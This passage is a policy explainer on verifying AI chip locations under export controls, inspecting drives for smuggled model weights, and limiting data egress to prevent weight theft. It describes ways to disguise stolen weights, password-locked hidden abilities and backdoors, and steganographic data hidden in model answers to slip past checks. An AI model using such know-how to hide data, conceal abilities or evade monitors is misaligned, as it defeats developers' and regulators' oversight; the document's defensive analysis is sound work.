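Requests are most efficient when BIS already suspects a particular company. At Megaspeed, for example, about 50,000 of 136,000 imported chips are reportedly unaccounted for. If those figures are right and the company could not produce the missing chips, seven random requests would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

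### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. A landmark server sends the chip an attestation request and measures how long the signed reply takes. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay gives the maximum distance between that chip and the server.

A signal that travels at speed *v* for a time *t* covers a distance of *v* × *t*. Since it has to go to the chip and back, the chip can be at most half that distance away:

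distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within about 100 km of the sender if the signal went through fiber, and within 150 km by any route. The second limit is safer, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

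A short delay proves that the chip is near the landmark server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A long delay leaves the chip's location uncertain, because a congested network or someone deliberately slowing the reply can cause a long delay even if the chip is in the next building. After a slow reply, the server can try again, or BIS can use another check.

Even a rough distance limit can often rule out that a chip is in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would take more than 12 milliseconds. A signed reply within 5 milliseconds would put the chip within 750 km of the server. Northern Vietnam borders China, so a landmark server there would have to be much closer to the data center. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found fewer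 than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes the 20-mile estimate to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The method can't locate a chip during shipping or storage, because a chip needs power and a network connection to reply. If smugglers take servers to China before anyone installs them, BIS can't distinguish their chips from those that honest customers are keeping in a warehouse, since neither group replies. One remedy would be a deadline for the first signed reply after delivery. Some data centers stay offline for security reasons and would need inspections instead.

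The distance limit also holds only if the chip's key stays secret and the landmark server is trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify the measurements. An unusually fast connection can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds. This error doesn't arise if the checker assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A state could plausibly attempt such attacks, so by Avellar and Grunewald's definitions the method may deserve a medium rating rather than a high one.

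Still, it is the only one of these checks that could cover most running chips almost continuously. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways of locating chips and finds delay-based methods the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the idea on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first filter and send auditors or inspectors where the results look wrong.

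### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was running in. Nvidia now plans to require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" abroad, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says customers can use the tool when BIS audits them. The company also continues to visit customers' sites after delivery.

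TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read this data but not change anything. It works on three generations of chips but supports attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips that feature in several of the smuggling cases.

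Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to customers who refuse. The tool currently covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone has reportedly imported.

### Checking customers and uses

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company may rent time on a server that has never left Malaysia, or it may own the Malaysian company that bought the server. Exporters therefore also check their customers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect the names of owners and directors, the addresses of data centers and the intended use, and to compare these with US government blacklists. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden owners, but it is only as good as its data. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check medium. Independent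 auditors could review whether exporters had done these checks, because an exporter that wants the sale has a reason not to check carefully.

Auditors could also check whether a customer's declared use fits its business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips should attract attention. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order.

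For rented chips, auditors could estimate how much computing each customer has done, using the cloud provider's logs and bills:

operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A customer who runs 1,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10^24 operations. Estimates like this would help BIS enforce a limit on how much computing power a foreign cloud company may sell to certain customers. A customer could stay under the limit by splitting the work between providers, unless the providers shared information. Avellar and Grunewald also caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

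### BIS's resources

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. That $122 million is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

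The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill requiring checks on exported chips would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees. They would cost an average of $240,000 each per year, or $12 million in total through 2031. At that rate, even the whole $450 million would pay for fewer than 1,900 people, and BIS oversees many technologies besides AI chips.

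These numbers are small compared with the number of chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 to China. If all of them had shipped, each of the ten new employees would have had 88,000 chips to monitor. At five minutes per chip, checking Megaspeed's 136,000 chips by hand would take one inspector more than five years of working time, while checking a random sample of 60 would take five hours.

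Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private companies to do most of the checking. But BIS does not yet have a central chip registry or a system for accrediting auditors, so a one-year timetable looks optimistic for checks that depend on them.

More money may not solve every problem. Lau and colleagues summarize a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

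### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). In early December, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed, but the leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

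Accounts differ on whether the Act would require location technology. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes it as requiring location tracking, while ZDNet Korea says the amended bill does not force companies to add it. The wording has changed, and an August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification."

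The latest public text is from June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the defense bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern, and lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
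- periodic statements from a US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- delay-based location verification with landmark servers
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Under this text, Commerce could require location technology but would not have to. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the final negotiations and describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which fits the June text.

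Commerce would have a year after the Act became law to issue a final rule. It could require stronger mechanisms after a study due within two years. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates that the stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, and notes that an early version gave Commerce only 180 days to require the first ones. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. That is a fair reading of the text, but nothing in it prevents Commerce from insisting on surprise visits. Under the June text, Commerce may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not have to, and random return requests would be impractical without one.

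### Objections to tracking

Nvidia has objected, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favor of the Act, replies that the Act explicitly forbids these things. The June text is weaker, because it only avoids directing Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that seriously undermines a chip's security, and another clause leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. Delay-based verification doesn't need a kill switch, but it does need extra software that communicates with outside servers, and attackers could look for flaws in that software.

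Customers may also not want a foreign government to know where their chips are and who uses them. The Center for AI Safety responds that companies, not the government, would prove that the chips are in authorized places, and that on-site audits could cover offline data centers. This is only partly reassuring, because Commerce could demand the information for its own records. The amount of data collected depends on the method. A landmark server needs only a chip's signed reply and how long it took to arrive, while Fleet Intelligence collects more data and sends it to Nvidia. The June text also requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy laws.

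The sales objection is that customers will avoid American chips that come with tracking. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the Act with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The writer fears that Huawei could benefit in the same way, and notes that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Because those sales were in China, where American chips face much stricter limits, they are weak evidence that a cloud company in Malaysia, for example, would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check.

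The Act could help some sales. Commerce would have to consider relaxing export limits for chips with security mechanisms, and relaxing them might open markets that are now closed. If the requirements put American companies at an undue disadvantage, Commerce could waive them in some circumstances, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

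## Searching storage devices and recognizing a model file

In early March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later flew home with the results, including a model's parameters. Because the chips stayed in the data center, neither a customs search for servers nor a check of the chips' location would have detected the transfer.

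### The hard-drive trip

The 60 drives contained 80 TB in total. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the total as 4.8 petabytes because it counts 80 TB for each drive. No hard drive on sale in 2025 was that large, but 80 TB spread over 60 drives is about 1.3 TB each, which is an ordinary amount.

The results that the engineers took home came to several hundred gigabytes. The table assumes 500 GB.

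| | Outward journey | Return journey |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Spreadsheets, images and video clips | Results, including model parameters |
| Size | 80 TB | About 500 GB |
| Drives needed, at 1.3 TB each | 60 | 1 |
| Time over a 100 Mbit/s connection | 74 days | 11 hours |
| Time over a 10 Gbit/s connection | 18 hours | 7 minutes |

The engineers chose to fly because they expected an internet transfer to take months, which fits the slower connection in the table. Tom's Hardware reports that they also wanted to avoid attracting attention. They could have sent the finished model, which was the valuable part, home overnight even over the slow connection. Border officers therefore had a better chance of noticing the data on its way out than the model on its way back.

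It is unclear whether either journey broke a law. The US controls the export of the chips, but they usually pass through several intermediaries between Nvidia and a Chinese company that rents them. In May 2025, two months after the flight, the US government issued guidance telling American companies to prevent customers from training Chinese models on US chips (a later section covers the rules on renting). The Chinese company had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing users more strictly, the data center asked the Chinese company to use a Malaysian company instead. The Chinese company registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

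Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Servers with Nvidia's AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia at the time, and the ministry said data centers could make their own commercial decisions. The permit rule that Malaysia introduced later that year covers chips that leave or pass through the country, and these chips did neither. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, having carried drives in one piece of luggage the year before. This shows that they expected questions, but not that they made a false declaration.

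Chinese law could also apply to taking the data out of China. China requires a government security assessment before companies export what it classes as important data, or personal information about very large numbers of people. Spreadsheets, images and video clips may or may not contain such data.

### What border officers may search

US officers could search someone who left California with stolen weights, though they had no role in a flight from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive in force since January 1, 2026, covers disks, tapes and flash drives as well as phones and laptops, and applies to people leaving the country as well as those arriving. It lists export-controlled information and stolen proprietary information among the things searches can uncover.

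Officers need no suspicion for a basic search, in which they look through a device's contents. An advanced search, in which they connect equipment to copy or analyze the contents, requires a senior official's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern. Plugging a portable drive into a government computer just to view its files still counts as a basic search. An officer can therefore read the file names and sizes on any traveler's drive, but calculating hashes or comparing weights would probably count as an advanced search.

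Both kinds of search cover only data on the device. Officers have to disconnect it from any network first and may not use it to open files stored only online. They will therefore not find weights that a traveler leaves in cloud storage and downloads after landing.

Searches are becoming more common. The figures below come from *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, the law firm Steptoe's guide for Chinese companies, and UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%*, which reports data the agency gave to the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The US fiscal year begins in October.

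| Fiscal year | Devices searched | Share that were advanced searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41,767 | 9.6 percent |
| 2024 | 47,047 | 9.2 percent |
| 2025 | 55,318 | 7.9 percent |
| 2026, first nine months | 52,080 | 8.8 percent |

In fiscal year 2025, officers searched the devices of about one in 7,600 of the more than 419 million arriving travelers, and carried out an advanced search for about one in 96,000. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union told CBC that the totals don't explain why searches have increased. The totals also combine storage drives with phones, and searches for controlled technology with those about a visitor's right to enter. At these rates, officers are unlikely to search the device of a courier carrying model weights unless someone has tipped them off.

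In Malaysia, where the engineers landed, the law also gives officers broad powers. The *Customs Act 1967* has sections on searching people who arrive, opening packages and accessing computerized data. It defines goods to include any kind of movable property, which would cover a suitcase of hard drives. Police can also demand passwords and decryption codes during a search, according to a legal summary from the Global Network Initiative (2017), though that power comes from the criminal procedure code, not customs law. If officers had looked at the engineers' drives, they would have found spreadsheets, pictures and videos, which people carry across borders every day.

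### Encrypted drives

Officers learn even less if the traveler has encrypted the whole drive. They can read the maker, capacity and serial number on the case, and can sometimes identify the encryption program. The rest of the data looks random, so they can't tell whether the drive holds a model, a film collection or only random data.

Whether inspectors can guess the password depends on its length. Encryption programs are designed to make each guess slow. A computer making 10,000 guesses per second would need 242 days to try every password of eight random lowercase letters, and a thousand such computers would need about six hours. If the password were six random words from a list of 7,776, the thousand computers would need about 700 million years to try every combination.

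The easier way to get into a locked device is to ask the traveler to unlock it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection requires travelers to present devices in a condition that allows inspection. If officers can't get past the encryption, they may keep the device, ordinarily for up to five days unless managers approve an extension. They may also seek technical help with decryption, even without suspicion. Steptoe explains that travelers can decline to give a passcode, but officers may respond by seizing the device, holding the traveler for longer or refusing entry to a foreign visitor.

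These powers work poorly against an organized smuggler. The sender can keep the key and transmit it after the drive arrives, so the courier can't reveal it under any pressure. If officers keep the drive, the sender loses only cheap hardware. An encrypted drive also isn't suspicious in itself. Steptoe advises companies to encrypt any sensitive data that employees have to carry, and preferably to send employees abroad with clean devices.

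### File format, size and exact matches

If the drive is readable, a model is fairly easy to spot. Most developers publish weights in one of a few formats. A file in the popular safetensors format begins with a text header that lists the name, dimensions and numerical precision of every block of weights. An inspector can read the header in seconds and add up the weights. For example, a block of 8,192 by 28,672 contains about 235 million weights, which should take up about 470 MB at 16 bits each. If the block sizes add up to the size of the file, the file is probably a complete model.

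A smuggler can disguise a model by renaming the file, deleting the header or splitting the weights into pieces. Unencrypted weights still look different from random noise, because most of them are small numbers in a narrow range. Even a clearly labeled model may be harmless, since anyone can legally download many large models. The inspector therefore has to find out which model it is.

If nobody has changed a file, an inspector can quickly check whether it is a known model by calculating its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and looking for that hash in a list of known models. With the common SHA-256 method, the chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays hashes of large files, so an inspector can rule out most unaltered open-weight models. Developers of closed models could give customs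 the hashes of their files without revealing anything useful about the weights.

Calculating a hash requires reading the whole file, which takes about half an hour for 2 TB on a fast portable drive that reads 1 GB per second. Hard drives are slower, at perhaps 200 MB per second. At that speed, reading the engineers' 80 TB one drive after another would have taken more than four and a half days, nearly as long as US officers ordinarily keep a device.

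Compressing the model, fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data) or saving it in another format changes its hash. Separate hashes for each block of weights are more robust, because unchanged blocks still match after someone repackages the file or fine-tunes only some layers. They fail if every block has changed.

A failed match can also be informative. Suppose a smuggler takes a published model with one trillion 16-bit parameters and replaces the last four bits of each parameter with other data. That makes room for 500 GB, enough for a stolen trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The published model would still work, with about the precision of a common 8-bit format, and its header would look normal. But its hash would no longer match the original's, which would give the inspector a reason to look more closely.

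### Descent from a known model

An altered model usually still resembles the one it came from. An inspector can line up the weights of the two models and calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the weights in the same position in each model. The result is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two unrelated layers with *n* weights have a similarity of about 1/√*n* by chance, or 0.0003 for ten million weights. If fine-tuning shifts each weight at random by a tenth of the weights' typical size, the similarity is still 0.995.

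Compression doesn't hide the relationship either. If the weights follow a bell curve and someone rounds them to the best possible set of values, the similarity to the original is:

| Bits per weight | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

Real weights only roughly follow a bell curve, but all of these values are thousands of times higher than chance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress a model further than most developers do if they retrain it afterwards to repair the damage. When the researchers retrained random weights in the same way, the resulting model did no better than guessing. The stolen copy works only because it keeps information from the original weights, which an inspector can also look for.

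A careful thief could disguise the weights. Language models contain attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. In a simple attention layer, two blocks of weights, *W*_Q and *W*_K, affect the output only through the product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. A thief can choose any invertible matrix *O* and replace the blocks with

*W*_Q′ = (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*W*_Q and *W*_K′ = *OW*_K

The product stays the same, because

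*W*_Q′ᵀ*W*_K′ = *W*_Qᵀ*O*⁻¹*OW*_K = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K

The model behaves exactly as before, but the separate blocks may no longer resemble the originals.

Brown and colleagues studied this trick as a defense in which a developer keeps changing *O* so that fragments stolen on different days don't fit together. They found that a thief could get around much of this defense with singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into basic components, because the components of the product don't depend on *O*. An inspector can use the same fact to recognize a disguised copy, by comparing products instead of separate blocks. This is easier than the thief's task because the inspector only has to show that two models are related, not rebuild a working one.

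The main practical obstacle is access to the original. Anyone can compare a file with an open-weight model, and the dimensions in the header narrow down the candidates. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the comparison or give the inspector some of the model's weights or their components. A match doesn't prove theft, because many companies legally build products on open weights. The method doesn't work on distilled models, which have their own weights.

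### Forensic watermarks

A developer can prepare for theft by hiding a message in the weights. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark, enough to record when and on which server a copy was made. Someone who later found the copy could tell where the leak occurred. Computing the watermark for one layer took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, once the weights and data were loaded.

The method makes tiny changes to many randomly chosen weights. Each one moves up or down by

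shift = 6σ / √*R*

where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights chosen. If 10,000 weights carry one bit of the message, each moves by 6 percent of the spread, which is too little to notice. To read the bit, the owner adds up the chosen weights, reversing the sign of some according to a secret pattern. The original values mostly cancel out and leave noise of about σ√*R*. The shifts all add up in the same direction, to *R* × 6σ/√*R* = 6σ√*R*, six times the noise. Without the secret pattern, an inspector sees only ordinary weights.

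Fine-tuning could corrupt the message, so Brown and colleagues calculated the direction in which a batch of training text would push the layer and placed the watermark at a right angle to it. They also added spare bits for correcting errors. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and they recovered the whole message. But an error-correcting code of the size they used can reliably repair only about 7 wrong bits out of 511, or 1.4 percent, so an error rate close to 3 percent could make the message unreadable.

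Brown and colleagues call the watermark effective and cheap. It is clearly cheap, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. They also did not report whether it survives the extreme compression described in their paper. After that compression, they retrained models on 50 million to 1 billion tokens, at least 40 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief with copies from two servers could compare them and look for the weights that differ. The watermark is more likely to expose a careless thief, or an insider who doesn't know about it, than a state that expects a watermark.

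### Malicious code

A model file can be dangerous to the inspector's computer. Some older formats use Python's pickle system, which stores the model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding the model. Those instructions can call almost any function, so an attacker can use them to install a program or send files over the internet. They run as soon as someone loads the model. Models may also come with separate program files, which carry the same risk.

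Scanners read a file's instructions without running them and look for suspicious functions. This takes minutes at most and requires only the file. A scanner that blocks a list of known dangerous functions will miss any that aren't on the list. One that accepts only a short list of safe functions is stricter, but it also rejects some harmless files. An attacker may also damage a file so that the scanner stops reading it but the loading program still runs the code.

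Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a text header, although an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the program that reads the file. Fine-tuning or compressing a model normally removes malicious code from the weights file, because the user saves the new weights to a new file. But the code runs when the user loads the old file, before the new one is saved. Inspectors should therefore convert unknown files on an isolated computer that holds nothing valuable.

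### Abilities and planted behavior

A newly trained model, such as the one the engineers brought home from Malaysia, may not match any known model, so an inspector has to run it to learn what it can do. That requires software that supports the model's design and enough memory to hold its weights. Two Apple desktop computers ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 15 tokens per second. At that speed, answering 1,000 test questions with 2,000 tokens each would take 37 hours. A server full of AI chips could finish much sooner.

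A 1,000-question test measures a score near 50 percent to within about 3 percentage points. Moderate compression changes scores very little, as the 4-bit version of A.X K2 showed. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model from 16 bits to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5.

Fine-tuning can change which abilities a model displays. A smuggler could train a model to refuse dangerous questions, or to answer them badly unless the prompt contains a password, then reverse the training after the journey. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score shows that it has one. An inspector can try fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden abilities, but this takes more time and hardware.

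A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. For example, a coding model might write secure programs for everyone except users who mention a certain company. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

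Inspectors with access to the weights can narrow the search by using optimization to look for short phrases that change the model's behavior sharply, or by looking for unusual patterns in its internal calculations. If the model descends from a clean published one, they can also concentrate on what has changed. These methods work best when the inspector can guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. They are much less useful against an unknown behavior with a trigger that looks like normal text, and finding nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either, because ordinary training text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to change the model's response to it. Compression can weaken a backdoor by accident, but if it preserves the model's useful abilities, it may well preserve the backdoor too.

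### How long each check takes

The times below assume a model of about 1 TB and an inspector with the right equipment.

| Time | What to check | What the inspector needs | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Format, size and number of parameters | A readable file | Deleted headers or unusual packaging |
| Minutes | Known kinds of malicious code | A readable file and a scanner | New or deliberately damaged code |
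| Minutes to hours | Exact match to a known file | A list of hashes | Any change to the file |
| Hours to days | Descent from a known model | The original weights, or the developer's help | Elaborate disguise or very heavy retraining |
| Hours to days | Forensic watermark | The owner's secret pattern, and a watermark added before the theft | Deliberate removal, and perhaps extreme compression |
| Days | Abilities that the model displays | Hardware that can run the model | Training that hides abilities |
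| Not reliably | Absence of hidden abilities or backdoors | Full access to the weights helps | Passwords and unknown triggers |
| Not reliably | Contents of an encrypted drive | The key | A strong password that the courier doesn't know |

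## Limiting how much data can leave a data center

Border officers can find a stolen model only after someone has copied it, but a developer can act earlier by limiting egress, the data that leaves its servers over the network. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a hard cap on the total amount of this data. Most secrets, such as a password or a folder of emails, are small enough for a hacker to send out in seconds. A leading model's weights are far larger, so if the servers can send out little more than customers need, even a hacker who controls all the servers has to wait to get the weights out.

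A device that caps outgoing data only has to count bytes, so it can be simple and separate from the servers it guards. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts such limits with network taps, which collect and analyze the content of the traffic. A tap can reveal more, but it is more complicated and has access to customers' private data.

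The cap works best if the weights are larger than all the text the model sends out. Greenblatt imagined a 100 TB model that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. The books would take up about 3,200 TB as plain text, far more than the weights, but only 10 TB if compressed to 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt considered optimistic. But Kimi K3's file is 1.56 TB, so a 10 TB cap would leave room for six copies of it. Greenblatt later wrote that the trend toward smaller models had made the idea somewhat less attractive. It helps that models now do much of their reasoning in text that customers don't need to receive.

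Greenblatt guessed that a cap had a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and a 60 percent chance of being worth the effort even without that guarantee.

### What Anthropic, RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit how much data can leave its systems, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as more experimental than the company's other main measures. Anthropic did not publish the limits, but it expected to lower them over time, until even a hacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. The work also required staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, which already helped them detect intrusions.

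These controls were part of a security standard that was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. For comparison, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
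| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, such as top intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those organizations' top-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations for SL3 include restricting the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. Most staff need to run the model but don't need to read the whole weight file. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

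*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on caps. It is a first draft, published for a nonprofit task force whose contributors include security staff from leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in "weight enclaves," isolated groups of machines whose outgoing traffic a hardware device limits to a fixed rate. The limit would apply whether or not anyone noticed an attack. The draft gives no figure for the limit because the right one depends on the size of the model and on how long the developer wants a theft to take.

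An enclave would be inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. This setup could suit a company that uses a model for its own research, but not one that runs a public chatbot on the same machines. The developer could save bandwidth by doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves. Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap depends on the model being much larger than its necessary output, and that developers need other controls where this isn't true.

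### How long a theft would take

The basic formula is:

days to steal = effective file size / (daily outgoing data × share usable for theft)

The effective file size is the size of the weights after the thief compresses them. The usable share is normally well below 100 percent, because customers expect real answers and the thief must hide the stolen data among them. The table assumes a 1 TB model and 1 TB of outgoing data per day.

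| Usable share | Uncompressed | Compressed fourfold | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 day | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10 percent | 10 days | 2.5 days | 15 hours |
| 0.5 percent | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |

Brown and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to estimate a theft through customer accounts. They assumed a 3.6 TB model with 100 million daily users, of whom the thief controls 200,000. The thief can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their assumptions give these times:

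| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Also 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding a single image per day speeds up the theft more than 32-fold compression does. A developer can therefore slow the theft considerably by generating images, audio and video on separate machines, so that the servers with the most valuable weights send out only text.

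Brown and colleagues also estimated the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed, which is (1 − *p*)^days if *p* is the chance of detection per day. They assumed that *p* is 0.1 percent. For text alone, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If *p* were 1 percent, the thief would succeed only 15 percent of the time even with compression. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how much more noticeable a busier thief would be, so the shortest times in the table are probably too pessimistic.

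### Re-running answers to find hidden data

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A hacked server could change some of the words in its answers so that an accomplice with a customer account can recover data from them. If the changes are subtle, neither other customers nor a simple filter will notice them.

Rinberg and colleagues look for such changes by running the model again. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same model should therefore give nearly the same answer from the same prompt and seed. The provider logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server checks a random sample.

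The trusted server reads the logged answer in one pass and checks, at every position, which token the model would have generated after the logged tokens before it. This is several times faster than generating the answer again, and a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the checks at later positions.

Even honest answers don't match perfectly. Computers round numbers, and a busy server may add them in a different order, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 95 percent of the points in the outputs had only one continuation. For a Llama model on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8 percent.

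To avoid detection, a thief has to hide the data in token choices that rounding could explain. Suppose 2 percent of positions allow two plausible tokens. The thief can then send one bit at each of these positions, or an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if any token were allowed. In practice, the thief can send more than this, because the checker has to tolerate some unusual tokens that were legitimately produced.

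Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers to carry stolen data past the check. This is an upper bound, and a real thief would probably achieve less. The 200-day figure above comes from this result.

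The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who could otherwise use every bit of the traffic. Brown and colleagues' thief, who already has to write natural-looking text, hides at most 5 bits per word, or nearly 4 bits per token. The check would reduce that to about 0.08 bits per token, a slowdown of slightly less than 50-fold.

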